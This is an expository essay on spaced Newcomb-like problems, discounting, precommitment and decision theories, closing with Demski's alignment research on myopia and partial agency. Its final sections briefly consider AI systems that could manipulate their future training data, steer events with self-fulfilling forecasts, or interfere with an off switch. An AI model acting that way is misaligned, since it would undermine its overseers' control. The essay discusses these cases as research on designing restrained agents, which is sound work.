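The predictor in Demski's original question was a learner much slower than the agent. Researchers call this version "agent simulates predictor". According to *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, extra computing power appears to hurt the agent in this problem, which comes from Gary Drescher and which Vladimir Slepnev has formally modeled.

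A fast agent can harm itself by running the predictor's program to find out what is in the opaque box before choosing. Whatever it finds, it does better by taking the $1,000 in the other box too. The predictor is too slow to follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it only has to recognize that an agent which calculates the prediction first will take both boxes, and so it leaves the opaque box empty.

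Kosoy doubted that a weak predictor could be reliable against a much more powerful agent, because the agent could calculate the prediction and then do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular motive to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. This is true when the agent finds the box empty, since it has no motive to leave the $1,000 as well. But if it finds the box full, it gains $1,000 by defying the prediction. The predictor can still be right about an agent that would do this, but only by predicting that it will two-box.

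Kosoy also wondered whether the problem was fair. She had once joked about a "predictor" whose single line of code makes it defect, with a comment saying that it defects only because it knows you will. Nobody should one-box against that program, since it defects whatever the agent does. Demski agreed that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough, but he had in mind one that can follow at least the beginning of the agent's thinking.

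An agent could use this by deciding early. If it settled on one-boxing near the start and refined its probabilities afterwards, a slow predictor would see the decision and fill the box. The predictor couldn't see that decision if the agent spent all its time calculating probabilities and chose only at the end. Deciding early works only if the later thinking can't overturn the decision, because otherwise the predictor would have to allow for a change of mind.

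Demski suggested that the agent could learn that deciding early is a good idea by spending the first part of its thinking time training itself on smaller, randomly chosen problems, in which two programs see each other's source code and then play a game. It would treat each problem as a separate episode and try only to get the best score in that one. Early decisions bring better scores wherever being predictable helps, so the agent could learn to make them without caring about the future at all. Demski granted that it might learn this too late, in which case its best option would probably be to two-box.

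Kosoy thought this sounded reasonable and described how her own kind of learner might do it. On each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state, including its random bits, and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate. If it fails, the predictor may guess wrongly, and in Kosoy's example it assumes the agent will defect.

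The agent can then learn the partial hypothesis that the opaque box will be full if it avoids computationally intensive programs and one-boxes. Kosoy's learner follows whichever hypothesis guarantees the highest payoff, and this one guarantees $1,000,000 a round. The agent might also learn exactly how the prediction depends on its internal state, but that hypothesis doesn't specify what its state will be, so it guarantees only $1,000. The learner therefore settles on using little computation and taking one box.

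The construction depends on what the predictor does when it can't simulate the agent. If it assumed that such an agent would one-box, the agent could run a computationally demanding program, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000, so it would learn to be unpredictable. Kosoy rules this out by assuming that nobody can exploit the predictor. She also has to give the agent a prior that allows for programs having side effects on the world, so that it can discover that running too much computation leaves the opaque box empty. She considered such a prior more realistic, though it has a drawback.

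The reward for using little computation arrives in the same round, so the spacing between rounds no longer matters once the agent has learned the rule. By this stage Kosoy and Demski had both described an agent that one-boxes because it has learned to be predictable. Neither had shown that it would be a mistake for an agent that fails to learn this to take both boxes once they have been prepared.

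### Whether a plan gives the agent a reason to keep it

Philosophers have argued about that question for decades, usually without considering discounting. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend one-boxing with an idea close to Demski's early decision. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has left. They see a decision as an extended process that must fit with the person's other intentions over time, and they argue that this coherence links the choice to the prediction.

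Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, whose car has broken down in the desert, is a common example in this debate. The only other driver will take him home for a reward, but the hitchhiker can't pay until he gets there and can't lie convincingly. Greene sets the reward at $1,000 and treats the rescue as worth a million. Once home, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. If he always does what is best at the moment of choice, he won't pay, so the driver will foresee this and leave him in the desert. Greene calls this an open Newcomb problem because the hitchhiker knows the driver's prediction before he chooses whether to pay.

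Edward McClennen answers that a rational person can be resolute. Someone who sees that a plan is best may resolve to follow it and later do so, even though another act would then leave them better off. A resolute person pays the driver because they decided to, without any device that forces them.

If Demski's agent practises resolute choice and the predictor can recognise its resolve, the agent will resolve today to one-box at every later meeting, and will keep that resolution. But it made no such resolution before today's boxes were filled, so it takes both of them. This is the plan worth $1,881 at a spacing of 700 days, and the agent carries it out without a commitment device. If the predictor predicts only from the agent's record, an exponential discounter has no reason to make the resolution.

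Greene objects that McClennen's theory helps only people who know in advance that someone will predict their choice. David Gauthier's proposal avoids this problem because it doesn't require an actual resolution. On his view, a person should perform an act if, at some earlier time, the best plan included it. But the answer then depends on which earlier time one picks. The best plan before the driver's prediction is to pay, but a minute after it, with the hitchhiker already in the car, the best plan is to keep the money.

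Evaluating plans from an arbitrary earlier time doesn't work either, because the best plan can depend on which time is chosen. Greene imagines a second predictor who acted before the first one and awarded a billion dollars to anyone likely to accept the $1,000. The best plan before both predictions is to accept the $1,000, but between them it is to refuse. He therefore proposes that people follow the plan that would have been best at the beginning, before any prediction. On this rule, Demski's agent should one-box even at the first meeting, provided the first prediction depends on its disposition. The rule handles these cases, but it requires the agent to give up $1,000 today for the sake of a situation that may have ended before the agent existed.

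It also matters that the predictor responds to what the agent will do, not what it intends. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You receive the money in the morning, before you are due to drink, and may then change your mind. The puzzle is whether you can intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do. Greene argues that someone who always does what is best at the moment isn't at a special disadvantage here, since they should form the intention if they can and drop it after midnight. This doesn't work in Newcomb's problem, because a good predictor will foresee that they will drop it.

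### Wanting to be bound

Causal decision theorists can accept nearly everything Demski says about commitments and still hold that the unbound agent should two-box. Binding yourself before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box, but one-boxing afterwards doesn't, so the first can be rational and the second irrational. Kosoy's original position, that the agent should two-box but would accept a visible commitment, has the same structure.

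Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended this sort of reply with cases in which choosing well at each step leads to disaster. In one of them, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. No single piece makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she does better by accepting each one. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after some large number of pieces, she could have had nearly all of the apple and stayed in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues blame this loss on her situation rather than her reasoning.

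Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalises their argument into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He rejects the principle, comparing it to an earlier attempt to defend decision theories by appealing to an ability to randomise. He also distinguishes between having an extra option that settles one's later choices and having the willpower to carry out whatever one plans. Willpower alone wouldn't help an agent that follows standard decision theory, because two-boxing would still be the rational choice under that theory when the time came, so McClennen's resolute chooser needs a different theory as well as a strong will.

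Greene mocks the principle by noting that the hitchhiker would also get home if he could charm the driver into rescuing him whether or not he would pay, but it would be odd to conclude that he stays in the desert for lack of charm. Greene is equally unconvinced by Allan Gibbard and William Harper's older reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. The driver doesn't care why the hitchhiker will pay. A man who would feel unbearable guilt about keeping the $1,000 may have an excellent reason to pay it on any decision theory, and the driver will rescue him too.

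These objections show that the predictor doesn't respond to an agent's inability to bind itself, but not that an unbound agent gains anything by leaving the $1,000 once the box is full or empty. To reach that conclusion, Greene also needs his view that a theory of rationality should make the people who follow it successful. A causal decision theorist can reply that a theory should identify the best act among those still available. Spacing and discounting don't affect which view is right.

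In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts for the sake of argument that ideally rational agents could bind themselves. Such an agent would one-box if it knew about the problem before the prediction. But it wouldn't decide to one-box when it reached the boxes, because by then it would be an automaton carrying out an earlier decision.

Schwarz is more sceptical about binding oneself in advance to one-box in problems one may never face. He imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, but people disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000, while those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. A reader objected that everyday life often rewards trustworthiness and seldom resembles the demon's game. Schwarz answered that real people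 also care about integrity and reputation, so their everyday choices may not be Newcomb problems.

Demski's agent has an advantage over someone who has to guess which demons are common. After its first meeting, it knows which predictor it will face again and what that predictor rewards, so it can bind its later choices with some confidence. Before that meeting, it doesn't know these things unless it can work them out by reasoning about similar problems, as Demski hoped.

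## Ways to restore one-boxing

A designer who wants the agent to take one box could make it more patient, let it bind itself where the predictor can see, or have it choose among whole policies instead of single acts. The designer doesn't have to settle whether two-boxing is a mistake to use any of these methods. None of them works against every predictor.

### More patience

Against a predictor that expects the last choice again, an exponential discounter takes one box if

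δ ≥ (k/M)^(1/T).

With the standard sums and meetings 700 days apart, an agent needs a daily discount factor of about 0.9902 to one-box, so the agent with δ = 0.99 falls just short. Raising δ to 0.9902 increases the present value of the next million from $880 to $1,014, and the agent one-boxes. But it would two-box again if the meetings were spaced further apart.

| Discount factor per day | Widest spacing at which the agent one-boxes |
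|---|---|
| 0.99 | 687 days |
| 0.999 | 6,904 days (19 years) |
| 0.9999 | 69,074 days (189 years) |
| 0.99999 | 690,772 days (1,891 years) |

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes the same weakness in planning generally. A horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and every horizon is too short for some task.

Kosoy fixes the environment and then lets δ approach 1. The usual alternative is to fix δ and ask how a learner behaves after a very long time, but she thinks this measures the wrong thing, because success a million years from now adds almost nothing to the expected utility of an agent that cares mostly about the next thousand years. She is interested in algorithms that take a lower bound on δ as an input and guarantee better performance as the bound rises. At any fixed spacing, a good enough guarantee will require one-boxing against a record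 predictor once the bound is high enough, but it gives an agent whose δ is 0.99 no reason to behave like a more patient one.

Whether a designer should raise δ depends on what δ represents. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, separate discounting that belongs to the environment from discounting that the designer adds to keep sums finite. An agent that has a 1% chance of being destroyed each day has a 0.088% chance of surviving 700 days. If the designer makes it one-box anyway, the agent gives up $1,000 for an expected $880. If the designer chose 0.99 only for convenience, raising it loses nothing the designer cares about, though Dewanto and Gallagher show that a higher δ slows learning.

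### Average reward

Since no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every spacing, the designer might stop discounting altogether. Simply adding up the rewards doesn't work if the meetings never end, because one-boxing forever and two-boxing forever both have infinite totals. The usual substitute is the average reward per step,

lim (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(m−1)) / m as m grows.

At a spacing of 700 days, permanent one-boxing averages about $1,429 a day and permanent two-boxing about $1.43. The ratio is a thousand to one at every spacing, because both payoffs are divided by the same number of days. An agent that maximises average reward will therefore prefer permanent one-boxing to permanent two-boxing against a record predictor, however far apart the meetings are.

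No finite stretch of time affects the average. An agent could take both boxes at its first million meetings, which would span about 1.9 million years, and one-box only after that. It would lose about a trillion dollars, but its average would be the same as if it had one-boxed from the start. So the criterion never gives the agent a reason to start one-boxing today.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* sums up a related problem as "Immortal agents are lazy". The agent described earlier may stop once and collect 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or more, depending on how long it has waited. If it lives for m steps and doesn't discount, it should wait until the last one. As m grows, the best stopping time gets later. In the limit, the plan is never to stop, so an agent that follows it gets nothing.

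The long-run average may also not exist. Suppose an agent one-boxes once, two-boxes twice, one-boxes four times, two-boxes eight times, and so on. Its average per meeting keeps swinging between about $334,000 and $667,000. This can't happen to an agent that follows a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states.

### Blackwell optimality

David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some δ₀ below 1, it is best for every discount factor between δ₀ and 1. Blackwell proved that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. Dewanto and Gallagher add that the range of discount factors divides into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. The Newcomb-like problem with a record predictor has two intervals, with two-boxing best below (k/M)^(1/T) and one-boxing best above it.

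The Blackwell-optimal agent one-boxes from the first meeting. If it waited until the second, it would gain $1,000 at the first meeting and lose $1,000,000 at the second. That net loss of $999,000 doesn't change an infinite average, but it still matters to an agent with δ close enough to 1. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes the comparison between policies as a series of tie-breaks. A policy's gain is its average reward, and its bias is how much it collects early on compared with that average. Policies with the same gain are compared on bias, those with the same bias on a further quantity, and so on. A Blackwell-optimal policy is best at every stage. More than two stages may be necessary, as in an example from Dewanto and Gallagher where two policies each collect a total of 2 and then nothing more. They tie on gain and bias, and only the third comparison favours the one that collects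 its reward sooner.

It is difficult to choose a δ above δ₀ because δ₀ depends on the environment. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that can have a reward of 1 immediately or a reward of 2 after five steps. Comparing only those two rewards, waiting is better when δ is above (1/2)^(1/5), or about 0.87. This is the Newcomb threshold with different numbers. Naik and colleagues point out that a learner can't know the critical value in advance, since it depends on how long actions take to have their effects. Demski's agent would need to know when its next meeting is to tell how patient to be.

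Choosing a δ extremely close to 1 to be safe causes other problems. According to Naik and colleagues, most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as δ rises. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a computer with limited precision may then fail to distinguish policies that differ only in their early rewards, so it can end up with the lazy solutions again.

The critical value can also be much closer to 1 than it is here. In the Newcomb-like problem, 1/(1 − δ₀) is about 102 at a spacing of 700 days and grows roughly in proportion to the spacing. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies a class of two-player games that includes Markov decision processes as the one-player case. It cites results showing that 1/(1 − δ₀) can be of the order of 2^(n/3) in a game with n states, which is about a million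 when n is 60. Standard methods for finding the best policy for a given δ take time that grows with 1/(1 − δ). It is not known whether any algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

A learner can instead estimate average rewards directly, without a discount factor, but this is harder to analyse. With discounting, each full round of updates shrinks the error in the value estimates to at most δ times its previous size, so the estimates approach a single answer. Without discounting, the error need not shrink, and adding the same constant to every state's value gives another solution. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that converges to a single answer, with data requirements that scale much as they do with discounting. The method evaluates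 a given policy, so it is only part of what a learner needs to find the one-boxing policy.

### Patience that grows, and patience added on top

Blackwell's existence proof requires a finite environment, and meetings with ever wider gaps don't satisfy that condition. With such gaps, an agent with any fixed discount factor δ eventually two-boxes. Suppose the agent first meets the predictor when it is 100 days old, then meets it again after gaps of 100, 200, 400 days, and so on, doubling each time. With δ = 0.99, it one-boxes as long as the next gap is 400 days or less and two-boxes from then on. With δ = 0.9999, it one-boxes until the gaps exceed 51,200 days.

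An agent that always gives a reward at step t the weight 1/t² does better. Each gap equals the agent's age at the time, so it always values the next million at a quarter of the full amount, or $250,000, and one-boxes. It would defect only if the gaps were more than about 31 times its age. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends such weights because nobody has to pick a time scale in advance, and suggests that people of age k may also plan for about the next k years.

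A designer might instead keep the agent's impatient objective and add a more patient one, but this can make a consistent agent inconsistent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Working every day is worth 3.00 in total, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, makes the same calculation tomorrow, and ends up playing every day, which is worth only 1.00.

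The same thing can happen in the Newcomb-like problem, because the sum of two objectives that discount exponentially at different rates doesn't itself discount exponentially. Let 99.9% of the weight on an immediate reward come from an objective with δ = 0.99 and the other 0.1% from one with δ = 0.9999. At a spacing of 700 days, the next million is worth about $1,812 with the second objective added, so the agent one-boxes. At 1,000 days, the next million is worth $948, so it two-boxes. But it plans to one-box next time, because the $1,000 it would give up then is worth 95 cents today and the million that would follow is worth $819. When the next meeting comes, it two-boxes again.

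Pitis's remedy is to let the rewards depend on the agent's history, so that the agent gets no further credit for playing once it has had its day off. Another remedy is for the agent to commit itself to the plan it makes on the first day.

### Learners that precommit

Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, works out what such a commitment looks like for a quasi-hyperbolic discounter in an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent chooses one plan at the start, by its preferences at that time, and never reconsiders it. Eshwar proves that the best plan is a special first step followed by the policy that an exponential discounter with the same δ would use. This is because β cancels out when the agent compares possible continuations.

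The learning algorithm keeps two sets of estimates. One set is for the exponential discounter and contains Z(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The other is for the first step and approaches

(1 − β)·r(s, a) + β·Z(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward. Eshwar proves that both converge, and checked that the algorithm finds the right plan in a small simulated shop. The shop could stock at most two items, which it bought for 5 and sold for 9, and it faced random daily demand.

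Eshwar's method helps in the Newcomb-like problem only at some spacings. With β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 a day and meetings 670 days apart, the precommitted agent two-boxes today and one-boxes at every later meeting, because an exponential discounter would one-box at that spacing. At 700 days, an exponential discounter would two-box, so the agent precommits to two-boxing at every meeting. The method removes the inconsistency Strotz described but not the one Demski described, because nobody in an ordinary decision process responds to the commitment.

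### What a visible commitment can't reach

A commitment can be worth making even if the predictor doesn't see it reliably. Suppose the predictor notices it with probability v and otherwise expects the agent to repeat its last choice. At δ = 0.99 and a spacing of 700 days, the agent gains from binding its next choice if v is above about one in 8,300. The threshold is higher for smaller stakes. With M = 10, k = 5 and a spacing of 100 days, it is about 13%.

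A commitment can't change a prediction already made. An agent that learns of the problem only at its first meeting, when the box is already empty, can bind all its later choices, but it still ends up M − k worse off than if the predictor had expected it to one-box from the start.

The same limit applies if the agent rewrites its own program, which is about the most thorough commitment it could make. Suppose it will face two predictors, one that reads its current program the night before each meeting and one that relies on a copy from the day it was built. If the agent chooses its new program for the effects the program will have, that program will one-box with the first predictor and two-box with the second, because it can't change what the old copy would have done. The agent will get $1 million at every meeting with the first predictor and $1,000 at every meeting with the second. An agent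 built to one-box from the beginning would get $1 million at every meeting with either.

Rewriting has an advantage over an external lock because a rewritten agent may have no wish to escape, whereas a locked-in agent will look for a way out each time it faces a full box. But a rewritten agent will also keep one-boxing if its circumstances change. If the predictor disappeared and left every later opaque box empty, the agent would forgo $1,000 at each meeting, though with meetings 700 days apart and δ = 0.99, those losses together are worth only 88 cents to it today.

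The agent also has to foresee the problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy complained that agents following the standard decision theories would commit themselves if they could, but the theories contain no mechanism for doing so, and the agents need "an external crutch".

### Updateless and functional decision theory

An agent doesn't need that help if it chooses a policy instead of an act. Under updateless decision theory, the agent picks the policy that looks best from the standpoint it had before it observed anything, and follows it without ranking the policies again as information comes in. McClennen's resolute chooser keeps a plan it actually made, whereas an updateless agent also keeps the plan it would have made beforehand.

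Functional decision theory makes the same choice in Newcomb's problem for a different reason. The agent regards its decision as the output of a computation that the predictor has also carried out, at least approximately. It then considers what would follow from each possible output, wherever the computation is run. If the output is "one box", the predictor will have got the same answer and filled the box. The agent doesn't have to believe that its act retroactively changes the contents. In the interview, Kosoy speaks of the two theories as one.

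Both theories therefore recommend one-boxing if the first prediction depends on the agent's disposition. They also solve the problem of the last meeting, where neither patience nor a late commitment helps.

Updatelessness doesn't restore one-boxing against a pure record predictor. An updateless agent ranks policies by its own discounted rewards, so if the first box holds the same amount for everyone, an exponential discounter whose meetings are 700 days apart still does best by two-boxing every time. An updateless agent differs from an ordinary one here only if its discounting isn't exponential. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.01 a day and meetings 100,000 days apart would two-box at the first meeting and then actually one-box at the later ones, because it would keep using its initial discount weights.

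The drawback of ignoring new information is clearest in counterfactual mugging, another of Kosoy's examples. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you a million dollars, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even when it knows the coin has landed heads and that it will get nothing in return. A causal or evidential decision theorist keeps the $100. Anyone who finds the payment absurd has a reason to doubt updateless decision theory, even if they like its answer to Newcomb's problem.

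It's also unclear how to state the theories exactly. A computation has only one output, so an agent that asks what would follow from a different output is asking about something mathematically impossible. Kosoy said in the interview that nobody had fully formalised updateless decision theory before infra-Bayesianism, and that her framework solves at least a very large class of these problems. The experiment by Aryal and colleagues supports her claim only for single rounds.

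### Learning what a policy is worth

A learner could discover the value of one-boxing without any such theory if it kept estimates for policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues report that most earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems took this approach, including Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018). Such a learner usually settles on the policy that, among those it considers, has the highest average reward when followed. It therefore settles on always one-boxing against a predictor that reads its policy, unlike the softmax learner, which drifts towards two-boxing.

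The number of possible policies is a problem for this approach. With two actions and 20 situations, there are already more than a million policies that never randomise. Bell and colleagues suggest a possible solution, the policy evaluation networks that Harb and others proposed in 2020. Such a network predicts a policy's reward from a description of the policy, so it can generalise to policies the learner hasn't tried. For instance, with M = 10 and k = 5, policies that one-box with probability 0.2 and 0.6 earn 6 and 8 on average, and a straight line through these results correctly predicts 10 for always one-boxing. Harb and others didn't study Newcomb-like problems, and Bell and colleagues consider the idea's practicality an open question.

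Another difficulty is that the predictor may need time to notice a change of policy. For example, the company that tested self-driving cars would have to keep them driving carefully until other drivers had adapted.

A simple model shows how long a trial may have to be. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the agent's last ten choices. The learner alternates between trials in which it always one-boxes and trials in which it always two-boxes, so each trial begins with the record left by the opposite policy. With M = 10 and k = 5, the average rewards are as follows.

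| Rounds in each trial | Average during one-boxing trials | Average during two-boxing trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 22 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 5 |

A learner that switches between one-boxing and two-boxing every ten rounds will conclude that two-boxing is more than twice as good. It needs trials of more than 22 rounds to learn that one-boxing is better, and if the meetings are 700 days apart, 22 rounds take 42 years. Population-based training had an easier task in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues, because the opponent responded after a single round.

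The learner could get accurate results sooner by ignoring the first ten rounds of each trial. But it would have to know how long the predictor's memory is, and it would leave out the reward lost while repairing a bad record. That loss falls in the early rounds, which matter most to an agent that discounts steeply. If the learner instead scored each trial by its discounted reward, at δ = 0.99 and a spacing of 700 days the second round would count for less than a thousandth as much as the first, so longer trials would hardly help.

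So the learner has to decide how to reduce a policy to a single score. Naik and colleagues point out that a discounted policy has a different value in each state, and that the ranking of policies can depend on how the states are weighted. In the Newcomb-like problem with the standard sums and a predictor that looks only at the last choice, the state at a meeting is the agent's record. If the learner compares permanent one-boxing and permanent two-boxing from the same record, two-boxing scores $120 more. If it weights each record by how often the policy produces it, one-boxing scores a thousand times as much, because it always starts from a good record and two-boxing always starts from a bad one.

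Naik and colleagues show that the second kind of weighting ranks policies exactly as average reward does, whatever the discount factor. A learner using this weighting would prefer permanent one-boxing at every spacing, even with δ = 0.99. The discount factor would then be only a setting of the algorithm and would not affect which policy counts as best.

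## What the argument shows about discounted reinforcement learning and full agency

Demski came to the spaced Newcomb-like problems while trying to define short-sightedness. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, had described a myopic AI system as one that considers only how best to answer the current question and ignores what its answer leads to. In "Partial Agency" (September 2019), Demski treated this as one case of partial agency, in which an agent leaves unused some of the channels through which it can influence outcomes. An agent with full agency uses all of them. A month later, in "Defining Myopia", he asked whether ordinary reinforcement learning with exponential discounting already amounts to full agency, and he argued from the spaced problems that it doesn't.

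### Channels an agent leaves unused

A predictor that reads the agent's policy gives the agent two channels of influence. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes and q the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. The average reward is

V = qM + (1 − p)k.

As p rises, V falls at the rate k if the agent treats q as given, but rises at the rate M − k if the agent accounts for q = p. The softmax learner that drifts towards two-boxing treats q as given.

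Demski describes the Nash equilibrium in game theory in the same way. Each player chooses the best strategy given what the others do, but ignores that the others know this strategy and have responded to it. He compares this to a stop-gradient, a deep learning instruction to treat a quantity as constant during training even though it depends on the parameters being trained.

Demski also sorts decision theories by how close they come to full agency. Causal decision theory is more partial than evidential decision theory because it recognises fewer channels of influence. An agent that updates on what it sees is more partial than an updateless one. An agent that discounts steeply is also partial, since it makes little use of its influence over the distant future. Demski suspects that full agency is an ideal that no agent can quite reach. For instance, the limit of no discounting isn't always well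 defined, and nobody knows how an updateless agent should treat mathematical facts that it hasn't worked out yet.

Partial agency can be what a designer wants. A forecasting system should fit its forecasts to the world without steering the world to match them, and a system that leaves its off switch alone is forgoing one way to influence events. Ordinary training seems to produce the first kind of restraint even when nobody designs for it. Suppose a neural network could make a slightly worse prediction today in a way that made tomorrow's data much easier to predict. Training adjusts the network after each example according to its error on that example, so it weakens whatever made today's prediction worse. Tomorrow's success strengthens whatever part of the network produced tomorrow's answer, which need not be the part that made the answer easy. Demski compares the parts that free-ride in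 this way to parasites, and expects them to eventually crowd out the manipulative ones.

A reinforcement learner keeps track of which earlier actions led to a reward, so it can coordinate with itself over time. But Demski argued that its learning is still "basically episodic", because it has to do roughly the same thing repeatedly and get feedback each time to learn anything. Discounting gives each episode a soft boundary, since rewards far enough away matter so little that they might as well belong to another episode. When meetings with a predictor are 700 days apart and δ is 0.99 a day, each meeting is almost a separate episode.

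### Weights for every decision

To state this precisely, Demski introduced generalized objectives. A generalized objective gives every decision n its own set of weights f_n(i), which say how much decision n values reward i. The agent makes decision n so as to maximise

f_n(1)r₁ + f_n(2)r₂ + f_n(3)r₃ + …

Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) had already covered weights that change with an agent's age, but Demski's weights need not look like discounting.

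He calls an objective myopic if its weights are not a function of i alone. The idea is that a consistent agent gives each reward one weight and uses that weight in every decision. Taken literally, though, this test classes exponential discounting as myopic, since δ^(i−n) depends on n. The test has to allow for rescaling by a positive factor, here δ^(−n), as the theorem about discounting that changes with age does. *A Model-Free Universal AI* includes such a factor in its definitions by dividing the agent's return at each time by a normalising sum of weights.

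| Objective | Weight f_n(i), for i = n and later | Independent of n, up to a positive factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | No |
| Episodic | 1 if i and n are in the same episode, otherwise 0 | No |
| Exponential | δ^(i−n) | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(i − n)) | No |

The hyperbolic objective fails the corrected test for the reason Strotz gave. Absolute myopia fails it more plainly, because the agent puts all its weight on reward 1 at its first decision and all of it on reward 2 at its second, and multiplying the first set of weights by a common factor cannot produce the second.

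Some aims don't fit the formalism, such as maximising the long-run average reward, which would require an agent to give every reward a weight of zero. Demski didn't want to treat myopic objectives as errors, since a designer may have good reasons to build a forecaster with the weights in the first row of the table.

### What the weights leave out

The spacing argument is a counterexample to this test. If the meetings are T days apart, an exponential discounter's weights are f_n(i) = δ^(T(i−n)), which pass the test at every spacing. But at δ = 0.99 and a spacing of 700 days, the agent gives the next meeting a weight of 0.00088 and the one after it less than a millionth. These weights are almost those of absolute myopia, and the agent two-boxes each time, as an absolutely myopic agent would.

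An exponential discounter gives the next meeting a tiny weight, but enough that it would pay $880 to bind itself there if the predictor could see the commitment. An absolutely myopic agent gives that meeting no weight and would pay nothing. The exponential discounter ends up in conflict with itself, even though its discount function is the approved one. This conflict can't be detected from its discount weights, because it comes from the predictor. So a consistent discount function is not enough for consistent agency when something in the environment responds to the agent's policy or commitments. Without such a response, as with a pure record predictor, exponential discounting is still sufficient.

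Demski mentions a second kind of behaviour that the weights do not separate. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, like a prediction of a bank run that frightens depositors into withdrawing their money. If several forecasts would each come true once announced, a system could choose whichever is easiest to get right. This earns a high reward on the present forecast, so even absolute myopia permits it, although most designers would want to prevent the system from influencing events this way.

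Demski's other definition of myopia is refusing certain Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and here each decision counts as a separate party with its own weights. This definition does cover the conflict in the spaced problems. If the agent visibly binds all its later choices to one-boxing, the value of its future rises from $1,001 to $1,881 at today's meeting, and from about $1,001 to about $1,000,881 at every later one. Every decision gains, so an agent that chooses separately at each meeting is refusing a Pareto improvement.

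The definition is also right for a record predictor that expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Suppose the agent has been two-boxing, and consider any plan that includes some one-boxing. Beyond the break-even spacing, one-boxing always loses more than it gains after discounting. The plan is therefore worse by the agent's valuation when it first one-boxes, because that choice is a net loss and any later one-boxing adds to it. So the plan isn't a Pareto improvement, and an exponential discounter that keeps two-boxing isn't refusing one.

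Demski states that an agent which takes every Pareto improvement must act on a single list of weights. The reason is a standard result about such compromises. If there are finitely many decisions and the agent can randomise among policies, then any policy that leaves no Pareto improvement maximises some weighted sum of the decisions' values. Writing w_n for the weight on decision n, that sum gives reward i a total weight of

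f(i) = w₁f₁(i) + w₂f₂(i) + w₃f₃(i) + …

which depends only on i. When the parties have settled their differences completely, they behave like one agent with one objective.

The drawback is that the Pareto definition identifies a myopic agent only by what it fails to do. An absolutely myopic agent and a hyperbolic discounter refuse different improvements for different reasons, and calling both myopic doesn't tell a designer what either is trying to achieve, whereas a generalized objective does. Demski was dissatisfied with the definition for this reason and because an agent can't take an improvement before it has learned what situation it is in. A usable definition must describe an agent that learns to take improvements.

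An agent's weights also don't determine whether it treats its decisions as linked. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. If it presses every time, it gets −9 in every episode after the first, compared with 0 if it never presses. Suppose the agent reasons that it thought the same way last time, so if it refrains now, it very probably refrained last time too. Refraining now looks better by 9, even though the agent gives no weight to the future. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning superrationality, and it is close to the evidential argument for one-boxing.

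The same result can occur without any correlation between choices. Suppose instead that pressing the button subtracts 10 from the reward of every agent living after step 1,000, and that the agent doesn't know which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that step 1,000 has passed, pressing has a negative expected value for the present step alone. So an agent that puts no weight on the future won't necessarily defect against its later self, just as one with consistent weights won't necessarily cooperate. Demski acknowledged part of this problem when he noted that decisions with myopic weights must not bargain with one another, or their separate aims would merge into one.

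### Whether any learner could reach full agency

Demski closed his post with a "sketchy conjecture" that no learning system can reach full agency, in the sense of eventually learning to take all the Pareto improvements. He based it on an analogy with mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. The hypotheses inside a learner compete for influence somewhat as people do, and the training procedure sets their incentives. Mechanism design is known for proofs that no set of rules can achieve everything one would like, and Demski guessed that something similar might hold for training.

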